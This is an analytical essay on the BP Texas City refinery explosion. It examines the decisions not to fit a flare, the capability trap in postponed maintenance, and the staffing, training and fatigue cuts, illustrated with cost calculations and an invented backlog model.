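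A flare on the blowdown drum was a less convincing investment because the unit could already make gasoline with the open stack, and a flare would not have helped it make more.

### The chances to replace the blowdown drum

The refinery's owners had banned new blowdown systems that vented to the air under Process Safety Standard No. 6, which Amoco first issued in 1977 and BP later adopted. The standard also required the refinery to replace existing systems when it outgrew them or made major modifications. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that the standard had required the replacement of this drum, and identified three events that should have triggered it: the conversion of the tower to its present use in 1985, the installation of a new drum and stack in 1997, and the corrosion that had disabled the drum's cooling sprays by 2003. BP managers said after the accident that the 1997 work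 did not count because the refinery had replaced like with like, but the standard contained no such exemption.

Proposals to remove the refinery's open stacks also came up several times between 1991 and 2002. In 1991 Amoco's refining planners suggested a strategy for eliminating them, in response to changes in air pollution law. The next year they decided not to fund this separately in the ten-year capital plan, because they thought federal and state rules were unlikely to require closed systems in the foreseeable future. They told the refineries to find and correct any breaches of Standard No. 6 themselves.

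Also in 1992, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, cited the refinery because nine relief valves on a different unit did not discharge to a safe place. OSHA suggested a closed system with a flare as one remedy. Amoco contested the citation, and OSHA withdrew it in a settlement in March 1994. In return, Amoco stated that it had analysed the valves under the oil industry's own guidelines and that the hazards either did not exist or had been corrected. Those guidelines listed 16 causes of excess pressure but did not include an overfilled vessel. OSHA had the right to check Amoco's analysis but made no follow-up inspection.

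In 1993 Amoco considered a project that would have replaced every blowdown stack with a flare and installed new double-lined sewers for every process unit. Amoco turned it down because it would have cost $400 million.

The cheapest opportunity to connect the older unit to a flare came in early 2002, when BP was building a flare system for a neighbouring unit. The contracted engineers asked whether to make the new system's pipe large enough for both units. Sharing the pipe would save about 1,000 feet of piping, while a smaller pipe for the neighbouring unit alone would save $150,000. The refinery's manager replied that only the originally approved project should proceed, and that the policy was to "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases". The U.S. Chemical Safety Board attributes the decision to financial pressure and uncertainty about future regulations.

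Uncertainty about regulation gave BP a better reason to spend the $150,000 than to wait. A larger pipe would have let it connect the older unit later, whereas with the smaller one it might have had to build a second line. The $150,000 covered only the difference in pipe size, and connecting the older unit would have cost extra. In other cases, uncertainty can be a good reason to wait, because a new rule might make today's equipment obsolete.

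That summer the refinery began a project called Clean Streams to reduce benzene emissions. Its team considered turning the drum into part of a flare system but couldn't do so without an up-to-date study of the unit's relief valves. The refinery should have completed that study by 1993, but budget cuts had delayed it until at least the end of 2004. The team therefore chose to divert the liquids containing benzene elsewhere and leave the relief valves venting to the drum. As the estimated cost of Clean Streams rose from $6 million to $89 million, managers narrowed its aim in April 2003 to meeting the annual limit on benzene waste. They then cancelled the part for this unit because BP could meet the limit without it.

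In these decisions, the managers compared the cost of a flare with what regulators were likely to demand. None of the reasons that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found includes an estimate of how likely an explosion was or what it would cost. As far as anyone can tell, the managers left Δp × L out of the calculation, rather than working out the expected loss and deciding that other people would bear it.

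### What the accident cost BP

Rosenthal's ruling lists what BP's American subsidiary had paid or was committed to pay by March 2009:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlements of about 4,000 civil cases | more than $1.6 billion |
| Criminal fine | $50 million |
| Penalties paid to OSHA and the Texas environmental regulator | almost $21.7 million |
| Work required by the settlement with OSHA | $15 million |
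| Work required by the Texas regulator | $250 million |

The last item is mostly not a cost of the explosion, because the Texas regulator was already investigating the refinery's emissions before March 2005 and its order dealt with pollution from flares. BP later agreed to spend more than $161 million on pollution controls, maintenance and management, according to the EPA's *BP Texas City Clean Air Act Settlement* (2009). That agreement followed inspections that began after the explosion, but it settled separate breaches of air pollution law. Excluding both amounts, the total is about $1.7 billion, not counting damaged equipment or lost production.

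Nearly all of this was compensation. The criminal fine was only about 3 per cent of the total, though it was the largest a US court had imposed on a company for a fatal industrial accident. Prosecutors set it at $50 million, twice what they estimated BP had saved by not replacing the stack and not housing contractors off the site. They based the estimate partly on the $50 million BP later spent replacing 11 other stacks at the refinery. Victims argued for much larger fines, including twice the $1 billion the refinery had earned in the 14 months before the explosion. Rosenthal rejected this, reasoning that the profits had not come from the offence because BP made similar profits after it had shut the unit and begun safety improvements.

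In 2002, a company would have had little reason to expect even this fine. According to the Department of Justice's *British Petroleum to Pay More Than $370 Million* (2007), no one had previously prosecuted a company under this part of the Clean Air Act, which Congress had passed in 1990. Prosecutors also conceded that the law had not required BP to replace the stack.

Shavell's argument explains little about Texas City, because BP had the assets to pay for the damage. It fits a small chemical firm much better. If BP had reason to expect anything like $1.7 billion in costs, its own interest should have been enough to justify a flare, and the delays must have come from how its managers made decisions.

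### Judging the decisions without hindsight

The 11 other stacks cost about $4.5 million each to replace, so the accident cost BP more than 370 times as much as a typical replacement. That ratio alone doesn't show that BP was wrong to reject a flare, because BP was choosing between a certain cost and a small chance of a very large one, and a reasonable gamble can still turn out badly. BP also had many other hazards to spend money on. Its 2003 ranking of the refinery's 80 greatest risks of a major accident included neither this unit nor any blowdown drum. If each of those 80 had also cost $4.5 million to fix, a manager working down the list would have spent about $360 million before reaching the drum.

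A fairer test compares the money saved by a year's delay with the expected loss from the added risk. At a rate of 10 per cent, putting off a $4.5 million replacement saves about $450,000 a year. With a loss of $1.7 billion at stake, the replacement was worth making if it would have cut the annual chance of such an accident by more than about 1 in 3,700.

The refinery's history suggests that it would have. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found eight serious incidents involving this drum between 1994 and 2004. Two led to fires, and in six a cloud of flammable vapour formed at or near ground level. At about one cloud every two years, the flare was worth building if each cloud had at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a disaster on this scale. Managers in 2002 could hardly have foreseen a loss of $1.7 billion, partly because the number of deaths depended on where BP later put its trailers. For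 a loss a tenth as large, the flare would still have been worth building if each cloud had more than a 1 in 200 chance of causing it.

This estimate is rough, because some of the eight incidents came after the last decision and a flare would not have removed all the risk. At Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, operators overfilled a distillation tower that had a flare system, and the plant exploded after pipework from the flare's liquid-collecting drum failed. Managers at Texas City also did not have these figures, because the refinery had investigated only three of the eight incidents and kept no central record that would have shown a trend. That makes the individual managers less blameworthy, but not the company, which could have kept such a record for far less than the price of a flare.

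Some of these decisions look worse than others on this test. Amoco's refusal in 1993 to spend $400 million on a project that was mostly new sewers is defensible, although it could have asked for the price of the flares alone. Its successors had less excuse in 2002, when engineers were already designing a flare next door and a company standard had for 25 years called for removing such stacks.

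## How postponed maintenance accumulates

Calculations that consider a single delayed repair in isolation leave out its effect on other jobs that need the same mechanics. When a neglected pump fails, the mechanics who repair it have to drop the inspections they had planned for that week, and the equipment they did not inspect becomes more likely to fail. A backlog can therefore keep growing after managers have stopped postponing work.

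### The capability trap

Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened*, called this pattern the capability trap. They had spent a decade studying why companies' improvement programmes fail. They argued that a plant's output depends on the hours people work and on the plant's capability, which includes the condition of its machines. Capability decays unless people spend time maintaining it. A manager who needs more output can push people to work harder, which helps at once, or give them time for maintenance and improvement, which lowers output now and raises it months or years later.

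Once everyone is busy, extra hours of production have to come from time meant for maintenance. At first, machines no longer stop for servicing, so output rises and costs fall. Repenning and Sterman call these months a "grace period". Then worn equipment starts to break down, output drops below the target again, and the manager applies more pressure.

Managers can miss this because the pressure appears to work. Suppose a manager demands six more hours of work a week from each employee. The employees take two hours from breaks and web-surfing and four from maintenance and training. The manager sees six extra hours of work and concludes that employees had been slacking for all six, three times the true amount. When breakdowns rise a year later, more pressure looks like a remedy that has already worked. Employees who hide their shortcuts make the mistake harder to spot.

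In a chemical plant, postponed maintenance often starts with a budget cut. Maintenance managers still have to repair critical machines that break, so they cut spending on preventive work, training and better parts.

Repenning and Sterman developed the theory from two programmes at one carmaker, then saw the pattern it describes in almost every organisation they studied. The trap may be very common, or the description may be loose enough to fit most struggling companies.

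### An invented example

A small model with invented numbers shows how a temporary cut in maintenance can do lasting damage. A plant develops 1,000 new defects a year. A planned repair takes one unit of crew time, and a repair after a breakdown takes three. *Maintenance Fundamentals* (Mobley, 2004) gives the same ratio for cost, which is not quite the same as crew time. Each year a fifth of the backlogged defects turn into breakdowns. The crews have 1,100 units of time a year and deal with breakdowns first.

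If the backlog at the start of a year is B, there are 0.2B breakdowns, which take 0.6B units of time. That leaves 1,100 − 0.6B units for planned repairs. The next year's backlog is

B + 1,000 − 0.2B − (1,100 − 0.6B) = 1.4B − 100

A backlog of 250 stays constant, a smaller one shrinks, and a larger one grows. If the backlog starts at 200, the crews clear it in five years.

Now suppose that the plant cuts crew time by a tenth, to 990 units, for the first year only.

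| Year | Backlog without the cut | Backlog with the cut | Breakdowns without the cut | Breakdowns with the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (year of the cut) | 200 | 200 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 180 | 290 | 36 | 58 |
| 3 | 152 | 306 | 30 | 61 |
| 4 | 113 | 328 | 23 | 66 |
| 5 | 58 | 360 | 12 | 72 |

In the year of the cut, the plant has as many breakdowns as it would have had anyway, so the cut seems to do no harm. The budget returns to normal in year 2, but that year's 58 breakdowns take 174 units of crew time. That leaves 926 units, and the crews would need 942 to stop the backlog growing.

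Each year, a postponed repair has a one in five chance of becoming a breakdown that takes two extra units of work, so it adds 0.4 units on average. Postponed work therefore grows by 40 per cent a year and nearly doubles in two years. The plant can still recover if it acts early. In year 2, just over 56 extra units, about half of what the cut saved, would bring the backlog back below 250. By year 5, it would take about 154.

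These figures depend heavily on how little spare time the crews have. With 1,200 units a year, the tipping point would be 500, and the same cut of 110 units would do no lasting harm. If a breakdown took no longer to fix than a planned repair, there would be no trap. A real company can also hire contractors when its own crews fall behind, so a plant in the trap may keep running, but at a high cost.

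The model also leaves out danger. A broken pump gets repaired because it interrupts production, but crews who always deal with breakdowns first may never get to a broken alarm, since production continues without it.

### DuPont's maintenance programme

In 1991 the American chemical company DuPont compared its maintenance with that of the best companies in its industry. It spent 10 to 30 per cent more per dollar of plant than they did, but its uptime, the share of time its plants could run, was 10 to 15 per cent lower. It also employed more mechanics for the size of its plants, and those mechanics worked more overtime.

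According to *The Manufacturing Game*, an account from inside the project, many DuPont plants had already introduced better planning, scheduling or inspection, often with enough money and good technical advice. At some sites the gains soon faded. A similar effort in the 1960s had died out after managers moved its staff back to repair work, where they seemed more useful.

To find out why, a team spent a year building a computer model of a plant with 91 mechanics who handled about 500 jobs a week, most of them breakdowns. They then tried the remedies separately and together:

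| Change in the simulated plant | Effect on uptime |
|---|---|
| Better planning of jobs | +0.5% |
| Better scheduling of repairs | +0.8% |
| Inspections every 2 weeks instead of every 20 | −2.4% |
| All three together | +4.1% |

In DuPont's model, more frequent inspection without other changes made things worse because it took mechanics away from repairs. They found many defects, but without good scheduling the equipment often failed before anyone could take it out of service. The simpler invented model assumes that every hour of preventive work removes a defect, whereas DuPont's suggests that a plant in the trap can spend a lot on prevention and get little for it. The percentages are only illustrative, since some of the inputs were managers' estimates.

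The team, led by a manager named Winston Ledet, turned the model into a board game, which about 1,200 people had played by the end of 1992. Players who kept maintenance costs low did well for a while, but then their plants deteriorated. When players invested in planned maintenance, their costs rose and uptime fell at first, because they had to shut down working equipment to service it, and they came out ahead only later.

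Repenning and Sterman report that direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 per cent at the plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, but rose by 7 per cent at 23 comparable plants that had not. Pump reliability also improved faster at the adopting plants, where the average time between failures rose by 12 per cent with each doubling of cumulative operating experience, against 5 per cent at the others. A conservative estimate put the company-wide saving in maintenance costs at more than $350 million a year.

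The comparison group makes this better evidence than most companies' success stories. But the plants that took up the programme early may have had keener managers, who would have cut costs anyway. The results also concern only pumps and money, so they support the claim that preventive maintenance can pay for itself but do not measure how much it reduces the risk of an explosion. Despite the programme's success, company-wide cost cuts later reduced DuPont's workforce and limited its ability to extend the work to more plants.

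BP had seen similar results at its own refinery in Lima, Ohio. Cost cutting in the 1980s had left Lima with frequent breakdowns and little planned maintenance. In 1994 an equipment specialist, a training supervisor and an engineer introduced DuPont's game there. Maintenance costs rose by 30 per cent in the first six months, but managers who had played the game expected this and kept going. Pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998.

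One team at Lima stopped the refinery burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. The job took two weeks and cost $5,000, and members of the team had known how to do it for eight years. The whole programme cost $320,000 a year and was worth $43 million, according to people who worked on it. BP still decided in 1996 to sell the refinery, or to close it if it couldn't be sold. In July 1998 another company agreed to buy it for $215 million. The following month BP and Amoco announced the merger that brought Texas City into the group.

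### Falling spending at Texas City

When a new director took charge of BP's sites in the area in 2002, he thought the Texas City refinery was "in complete decline". The study he ordered that year counted more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in 2000 and 2001 and found many inspections overdue. BP's vice president for refining then asked how the site had got into such a poor state. A second study, the retrospective analysis of October 2002, addressed that question and is the source of the first four figures in this table. All five figures come from BP documents that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board obtained.

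| Spending at Texas City | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Total maintenance | 1992–1999 | −41% |
| Fixed costs | 1992–1999 | −52% |
| All capital spending | 1992–2000 | −84% |
| Capital for safe operation, health and the environment | 1992–2002 | −78% |
| Total maintenance | 2003–2004 | +33% |

BP's own analysts concluded that the refinery's problems were "clearly linked to the reduction in maintenance spending over the last decade". Amoco owned the refinery for most of that decade, so BP inherited much of the damage before making further cuts in 1999. Spending rose again between 2000 and 2002, but the analysts attributed the increase, apart from new energy and environmental projects, mainly to budget overruns from "fire-fighting unplanned events".

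The 2002 study called for another $235 million, mostly for storage tanks, docks and utilities. It proposed no specific sum for the process units, where the refinery heated and separated hydrocarbons, but recommended a further study of what they needed, which BP did not carry out. The $150 million programme of 2003 was also mostly for infrastructure. The worst accidents of the next two years happened in process units, so the money was badly directed as well as scarce.

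In September 2003 the refinery's staff assessed their own maintenance. The West Plant, where the 2005 explosion happened, fell below the minimum acceptable score on 22 of 24 elements. Most areas of the refinery lacked the people to investigate why equipment kept failing, so the same equipment would keep needing repair. Staff also reported that most planned improvements were "not implemented because of budget constraints".

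Much of the 33 per cent rise in maintenance spending in 2003 and 2004 paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns rather than postponed work. The rise may also have left the budget below its earlier level. If a budget falls by 41 per cent and then rises by 33 per cent, it is still about a fifth below where it started, although increases between 2000 and 2002 had already made up some of the difference. Accidental releases at Texas City rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Better reporting may explain part of the increase, but the refinery's equipment was also available for less of the time.

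In 1991 DuPont found that its plants had high maintenance spending and poor availability, and took this as a sign that they were stuck in repair work. Texas City's managers knew that breakdowns were expensive, but in 2004 they still set a goal of cutting maintenance spending to close the 25 per cent gap with other refineries. In the invented model, a plant that responds this way in year 5 cuts crew time when breakdowns are taking more of it than in any earlier year.

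We don't know how close Texas City came to a tipping point, because the published evidence includes neither a yearly count of outstanding repairs nor the crews' hours. But in a staff survey that BP commissioned shortly before the explosion, large majorities said maintenance backlogs were harming safety, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Investigation of BP Texas City Refinery Disaster Continues* (2006). The refinery's manager described a culture of "things not getting fixed".

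The refinery's records would probably have understated the problem. Its maintenance software, installed in 2002, let staff close a job even if nobody had done the work. It also produced no reports alerting planners to equipment that kept breaking.

### The furnace pipe and the unrepaired instruments

In March 2004, a year before the explosion, the outlet pipe of a furnace in another West Plant unit ruptured, and the fire caused $30 million of damage. An inspector had recommended in 2003 that the refinery examine the furnace's outlet piping, but nobody did. Towards the end of a turnaround, workers had found that the pipe wall was thinning, but the refinery restarted the unit without repairing it.

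BP's investigators, who included the refinery's own maintenance manager, wrote that "we have created an environment where people 'justify putting off repairs to the future'". They also described an "intimidation to meet schedule and budget". Schedule pressure is especially strong when workers find a defect late in a turnaround (a planned maintenance shutdown). A defect found in the first week can go on the job list, but repairing one found in the last week delays the restart, and the refinery loses production every day it waits.

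The unit that exploded in 2005 also restarted with known defects. During the shutdown, operators reported that the tower's level transmitter was faulty and its sight glass was dirty. Technicians had been unable to work on either while the unit was running because the valves that should have isolated the instruments from the process leaked. The refinery replaced those valves during the shutdown. Supervisors then decided that too little time was left to repair the transmitter and planned to do it after the startup, which the new valves should have made possible.

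The third known defect was in a valve for venting pressure from the top of the tower. Operators tried to move it on 26 February and again on 22 March, and it did not respond. They told a supervisor, who did not raise a work order and later signed a form stating that all the control valves had been tested and worked. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that this valve did not directly contribute to the overfilling, although BP's procedures should have prevented a startup while it was not working.

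Nobody knew that two alarms were also broken. On 22 March a supervisor stopped instrument technicians before they had tested all the critical alarms, because the startup had begun and he thought they had run out of time. He initialled the checks as complete. The independent high-level alarm on the tower had worn, misaligned parts. The alarm on the blowdown drum had a damaged float. Technicians had probably missed the damage in earlier tests because they often pushed the float with a rod instead of letting liquid lift it.

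More money would have fixed some of these defects more readily than others. A longer shutdown would have reduced the refinery's production but given technicians time to test the alarms. Repairing the transmitter might not have been enough, because its data sheet was out of date and a technician could have calibrated it to the wrong liquid density again. The sight glass mattered because technicians needed it to check the calibration. The refinery had no written procedures for maintaining any of these instruments, and writing them would have cost very little.

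### When it is safe to wait

Much postponement is good engineering. Mobley describes a type of pump that normally runs for 18 months, which a cautious plant rebuilds after 17. Some of those pumps would have run for much longer, and rebuilding them wastes labour and parts. Others, such as those that handle abrasive slurry, may fail before 17 months. Nowlan and Heap, two airline engineers quoted in the WBDG, an American guide to building design, concluded that overhauling equipment purely because it had reached a certain age did little or nothing to reduce failures.

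The usual alternative in refineries is risk-based inspection. Engineers estimate how likely each vessel or pipe is to fail and how bad the failure would be, and inspect the riskiest items most often. The method grew out of research by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers in the late 1980s. According to a review by TWI (2001), a British engineering research organisation, the analysis determines what to inspect, where, when and how, and the inspection findings must feed back into the next estimate.

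The invented model shows why this selection matters. If the 110 jobs postponed in year 1 had each carried a 1 in 50 chance of an equipment failure per year, instead of 1 in 5, the debt would have grown by 4 per cent a year instead of 40. Managers who can pick out such jobs can leave them for years without adding much work for the crew. They still have to consider the other consequences of a failure, because an unlikely failure of a furnace pipe can be far more serious than a likely failure of a water pump.

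A plant needs more than a good record to justify opening a pressure vessel less often. TWI accepts that a low risk of failure may justify a longer interval between shutdowns, provided that safeguards allow the plant to act if conditions change. Shutdowns are expensive, so companies have an interest in concluding that a longer interval is justified. The UK Health and Safety Executive's *Risk based inspection (RBI)* therefore advises its inspectors on how to examine companies that use this method.

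By this standard, leaving the furnace pipe alone in 2004 was indefensible, because the refinery knew that the wall was thinning and that the pipe carried hydrocarbons from a furnace. The decision to postpone repairing the level transmitter is harder to judge, because a delay of a few weeks can be safe if something else does the instrument's job. But at Texas City the sight glass was unreadable, nobody had finished testing the alarms, and the delay included a startup, when incidents are far more likely than in normal operation.

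Even with risk-based inspection, the refinery might still have postponed maintenance on the transmitter. It had judged that the transmitter was not critical and that an overfilled tower was not credible, and a ranking based on those judgements would have put the transmitter near the bottom.

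## How staffing and training cuts weaken safeguards

Even without a working level transmitter, the crew at Texas City could have discovered that the tower was overfilling by doing a material balance, which compares the flows in and out. Some 2,500 barrels of liquid went into the unit in three hours and almost none came out, so it had to be collecting somewhere. But the control system showed the two flows on separate screens and was not set up to do the calculation. The startup procedure did not mention it, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that BP had not taught operators how to do it.

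An alarm detects only the fault it was designed for, whereas an experienced operator may notice that two readings cannot both be right. Staff also inspect equipment, supervise newer colleagues and tell the next shift what state the plant is in. On an ordinary day, a refinery can cut back on this work and still make just as much gasoline.

### A crew sized for normal running

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that one board operator runs three units, each needing 15 minutes of attention an hour when running steadily. That makes 45 minutes of work an hour, so the operator may look underemployed. Then one unit has to start up, which takes 40 minutes an hour. The other two still need 15 minutes each, so the operator has 70 minutes of work every hour. The operator will have to leave at least ten minutes of it undone, and will probably skip the checks that no alarm prompts.

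If startups take up five days a year, the operator's workload still averages only about 45 minutes an hour over the year, and a manager who looks at the average will see no case for a second operator. The company does not need to employ one all year, but it does need somebody qualified it can call in for those five days. They matter because 60 to 75 per cent of major accidents in continuous processes happen outside normal running, according to CSB's *Draft Recommendations Evaluation for Public Comment* (2013), which cites the Center for Chemical Process Safety.

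Amoco knew that the staffing cuts it was considering could leave crews too small for emergencies. In 1994 a consultant compared its staffing with Solomon's benchmarks and found that cutting headcount by 18 per cent at Texas City and a refinery in Indiana would match the average of the best quarter of refineries and save $22 to $33 million. A cut of 31 per cent would save up to $61 million. The consultant acknowledged that crews would then have nobody spare to cover peaks such as emergency shutdowns. Two years later, an Amoco staffing review recorded employees' fears that a minimum crew could not handle upsets like those the refinery had already had.

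### One board operator for three units

After its 1999 cost target, BP merged two board operator jobs in this part of the refinery into one. It later gave the remaining operator a third unit. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's full report dates the safety review of that change to 2001, while its accompanying statement dates both the change and the review to 2003. Reviews of both changes recommended a second board operator for startups. The refinery brought one in only for certain steps, none of which applied on 23 March. In November 2004 a supervisor emailed managers that two board operators were needed to run the three units safely, particularly during upsets.

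BP had estimated that the three units took about 10.5 hours of work per 12-hour shift when all were running steadily. If each took equal time, and a startup only doubled the work on one of them, the 12-hour shift would require 14 hours of work.

The people who might have helped were away or busy with other work. The supervisor who knew the unit left that morning for a family medical emergency. The other supervisor on duty had spent 25 years at the chemical plant next door and had little technical knowledge of this unit. Two technicians who could have run the control board were working on another unit's turnaround, where BP paid them more. The lead operator was training two recruits and organising contractors. The startup procedure included a step to ensure adequate staffing, but a trainee ticked it off without anyone discussing it.

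It is harder to show that a second board operator would have prevented the explosion. He would have seen the same false level reading and had the same training. When the absent supervisor phoned shortly after 1 p.m., he too concentrated on the pressure and suggested opening a valve to relieve it. Still, a second operator with no other unit to run would have had three hours to wonder where the feed was going or to query the instruction about the storage tanks. He would probably have made the explosion considerably less likely, but a device that cut off the feed would have been more reliable.

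### Testing whether a crew is large enough

Accident records are a poor guide to safe crew sizes. In *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations*, Brabazon and Conlin (2001) found that investigators often mention heavy workloads but rarely blame the number of staff. They suspected that investigators took crew size as given. The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had seen chemical sites shrink their operating teams, and had commissioned Brabazon and Conlin to develop a test that companies could apply before an accident.

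The assessors choose several hazardous events, including the worst, and estimate how soon each would become unrecoverable. They then work through a series of yes-or-no questions with the operators, such as whether the control room operator ever goes out into the plant and whether he could be away for longer than the event takes to become unrecoverable. If he could, they ask how he would learn of an alarm and what would happen if his pager failed. The staffing arrangement fails the test if there is no reliable answer.

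A second part uses 12 "ladders" to grade factors such as fatigue, training and operators' willingness to shut a plant down. On the training ladder, informal instruction by colleagues is near the bottom, and regular exercises on major hazards are near the top. Before cutting staff, a company grades both its current crew and the proposed one, and revises its plan until the proposed crew's grade is at least as good. The method does not determine how many staff a plant needs, and a company can sometimes pass by improving its equipment instead of hiring.

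Brabazon and Conlin tried the method on a sample of events at two companies. At one site they found that an operator worked the night shift alone, so if he were incapacitated, an alarm or a toxic gas leak might go undetected. A separate hazard study had recently found the same weakness, which is some evidence that the method finds real problems, although the company already knew about this one. The trials were too short to show whether companies that use the method have fewer accidents. HSE's *Human factors* nevertheless calls the method essential guidance for assessing staffing before and after a change.

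The method also covers only control rooms and leaves out maintenance crews and emergency teams, as *Safe staffing levels* (Wright and King, 2020) points out. The paper describes newer guidance from the Energy Institute, a professional body, under which a company lists its most demanding situations, works out the staff each requires, and then allows for secondary duties. If paperwork and similar tasks take a quarter of everyone's time, a job that needs four people needs at least five. The paper also says that some companies get staffing wrong by applying benchmarks from other sites too literally, and some by making no allowance for abnormal events. The 1994 study for Amoco used a benchmark and openly accepted that this left no spare staff for peaks in workload.

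A better method might have changed little at Texas City, because BP had already reached the right answer in its own reviews and the refinery had not acted on it.

### Training for events that seldom happen

Operators learn routine work by doing it, but they may go years without seeing a serious upset. An operator who learned on the job at Texas City would practise a startup only if one happened during his training. After that, BP expected him to spend five hours a year reviewing startup and shutdown procedures. Its two-day troubleshooting course did not cover the consequences of overfilling a tower.

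Between 1998 and 2004 BP halved the budget of the department that trained the refinery's staff, from $2.8 million to $1.4 million, and cut the department from 28 people to eight. These figures cover all of BP's sites in the area. The refinery received about 60 per cent of the total, so its share of the saving was about $840,000 a year, less than 0.1 per cent of its 2004 profit. The department moved much of its teaching to computers, which its head later called "a business decision to minimize costs". The computer lessons mostly tested facts, such as which alarm belonged to which piece of equipment.

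The unit had a training coordinator, but audits found that he spent only about 5 per cent of his time on training. He spent the rest on jobs such as filling in for absent supervisors and helping with turnarounds. A headcount would have included him as a trainer and so understated how much training the unit had lost.

From 2000, the training department urged managers to buy simulators on which operators could practise handling emergencies. The chemical plant next door already had them. In 2003, an investigation of an incident elsewhere in the refinery recommended that BP consider simulator training for all board operators. According to the head of training, managers always objected to the cost of buying the simulators and keeping them up to date.

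A simulator would have helped on 23 March only if someone had programmed it to include an overfilled tower, and the refinery's engineers did not consider overfilling a credible event. Practice at calculating material balances would have helped in any scenario.

Cost is a weaker excuse for the lack of "gun drills", in which a crew talks through an emergency, because they need no equipment. The review of the third unit had asked for either a simulator or an effective programme of drills. BP recorded that the programme existed, but auditors found no sign of it in 2003 or 2004. The board operator's training record lists one drill, in May 2004. Somebody still has to organise drills, and four process safety posts in that part of the refinery were vacant.

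### Overtime and tired operators

A company can cover a shortage of operators with overtime. A post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 42 hours each for four operators. If one leaves and the company doesn't hire a replacement, the other three must work 56 hours each. Overtime usually costs more per hour, but the company saves the cost of recruiting and training a fourth person, and its headcount compares better with those of other refineries.

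At Texas City, overtime averaged 27 per cent over four years, and several employees exceeded 68 per cent. The Baker Panel considered these rates excessive and a symptom of understaffing. Hours were longer during turnarounds, when BP expected operators to work 12 hours a day, seven days a week. By 23 March, the board operator had worked this schedule for 29 days, and the lead operator on the same shift had worked it for 37 days. The union's contract with BP set a minimum number of weekly hours but no maximum.

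The board operator said that he had been sleeping five to six hours a night and felt most rested after seven. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board put the shortfall at an hour and a half a night, or 43.5 hours over the 29 days. Tired people tend to fixate on one aspect of a problem. The crew repeatedly tried to lower the pressure without asking why it kept rising, and the investigators concluded that fatigue had probably contributed.

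"Probably" seems right, because the estimate of lost sleep depends on one man's account of his habits, and well-rested operators with a false level reading might have made the same mistake. Crews had also filled the tower above the transmitter's range in most earlier startups, so fatigue is not needed to explain why it happened again. Fatigue better explains why nobody worked out the cause in the three hours that followed.

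### Limits on working hours

By 2005, US regulators had limited the working hours of pilots, truck drivers and nuclear plant operators, but not those of refinery operators. In 2007 the CSB asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, and the United Steelworkers union to write a standard together. The union had up to three representatives on the committee, while industry had 15 to 20. The union walked out in 2009, and API published the standard, RP 755, the following year.

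The first edition of RP 755 allowed seven 12-hour shifts in a row during normal operation and 14 during an outage, such as a turnaround. Either limit would have prevented the Texas City crew from working 29 days in a row. But API's own technical guide linked more than five such shifts in a row to reduced safety, and stated that no peer-reviewed research had examined 14 in a row for workers who commute daily. US nuclear rules allow 72 hours in any seven days, which is six 12-hour shifts, and require at least three days off in every 15 for operators during outages. RP 755 therefore permitted the longest runs of work just before a startup, when a refinery most needs alert operators.

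API argued that a company could safely allow longer hours if it had a full programme for managing fatigue, including factors such as workload and lighting. The CSB saw no evidence for this, and objected that most of the programme was optional because the standard said only that companies "should" adopt it. The standard did require workers to report when they were too tired to work safely, but people judge their own tiredness badly. HSE warned that regularly working up to the American limits would be unacceptable in Britain.

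A second edition in 2019 turned several recommendations into requirements and made the riskiest exceptions harder to approve. The CSB then accepted that API and the union had done what it asked, according to its *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2021). It based that decision on the revised text and on who had helped write it, and cited no data on hours worked, errors or accidents. The case for the standard therefore rests on research into fatigue in general.

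A limit on hours also does little for a site with too few operators. When an operator reaches the limit, the manager must leave the post empty or approve an exception. The union had proposed that companies count the shifts they knew a week ahead could be filled only with overtime, and aim to reduce them. API left this optional in the first edition, although the count would have shown where crews were too small.

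### Contracting out

Refineries hire contractors for turnarounds because they need hundreds of extra workers for a few weeks and cannot employ them all year. Contractors may also know a specialised job better than the refinery's own staff. The risk is greater when a company replaces its permanent inspectors or mechanics, because the departing staff take their knowledge of which equipment has given trouble before. The company also needs somebody who can judge whether the contractor did the work properly.

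Contractors need supervision too, and at Texas City organising them took some of the lead operator's attention on the morning of the startup. Contractors may not know whom to tell when something goes wrong. At one of the sites where Brabazon and Conlin tried their method, a contractor who caused a gas leak might have tried to report it to a control room operator who was out in the plant, when the correct step was to call site security. Two contractors answered correctly when asked what to do, but the site still decided to put up a reminder and add the question to its weekly audits.

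Contracting out can also move long hours out of the company's own records. To prevent this, API (2019) requires equivalent fatigue controls for on-site contractors whose actions affect process safety. None of this shows that contracting out helped cause the Texas City explosion. BP's own employees ran the unit, and the contractors in the trailers were victims of the explosion.

### When automation justifies a smaller crew

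A company can often reasonably argue that it needs fewer operators because machines now do much of their work. An automatic device that shut off the feed when the liquid level got high would probably have done more to prevent the Texas City explosion than a second board operator, since operators can get tired or misunderstand instructions. HSE had recommended such a device after a similar accident at Milford Haven in 1994.

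Unlike automation of that kind, which takes over a task, a computerised control room may only change how operators do theirs. In simulator experiments in Finland and Norway, which Brabazon and Conlin review, crews of different sizes dealt with five nuclear plant emergencies. Larger crews did better with conventional displays, which required people to gather and combine the readings. With advanced displays that combined the information for them, an extra person made little difference. That supports smaller crews, but the advanced displays also increased operators' workload, especially in the smaller crews. The researcher who reported this advised companies to study workload before cutting staff. Nuclear crews are highly trained, so refineries should probably be even more cautious.

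Automatic devices also depend on working instruments. In December 2005, nine months after the explosion, operators at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, overfilled another distillation tower during a startup. A newly installed level transmitter had failed while the outlet valve was closed, and flames shot out of two furnaces. An automatic cut-off that relied on that transmitter would have failed too. A company that replaces operators with automation therefore needs separate instruments for the cut-off and technicians to test them, which reduces the saving.

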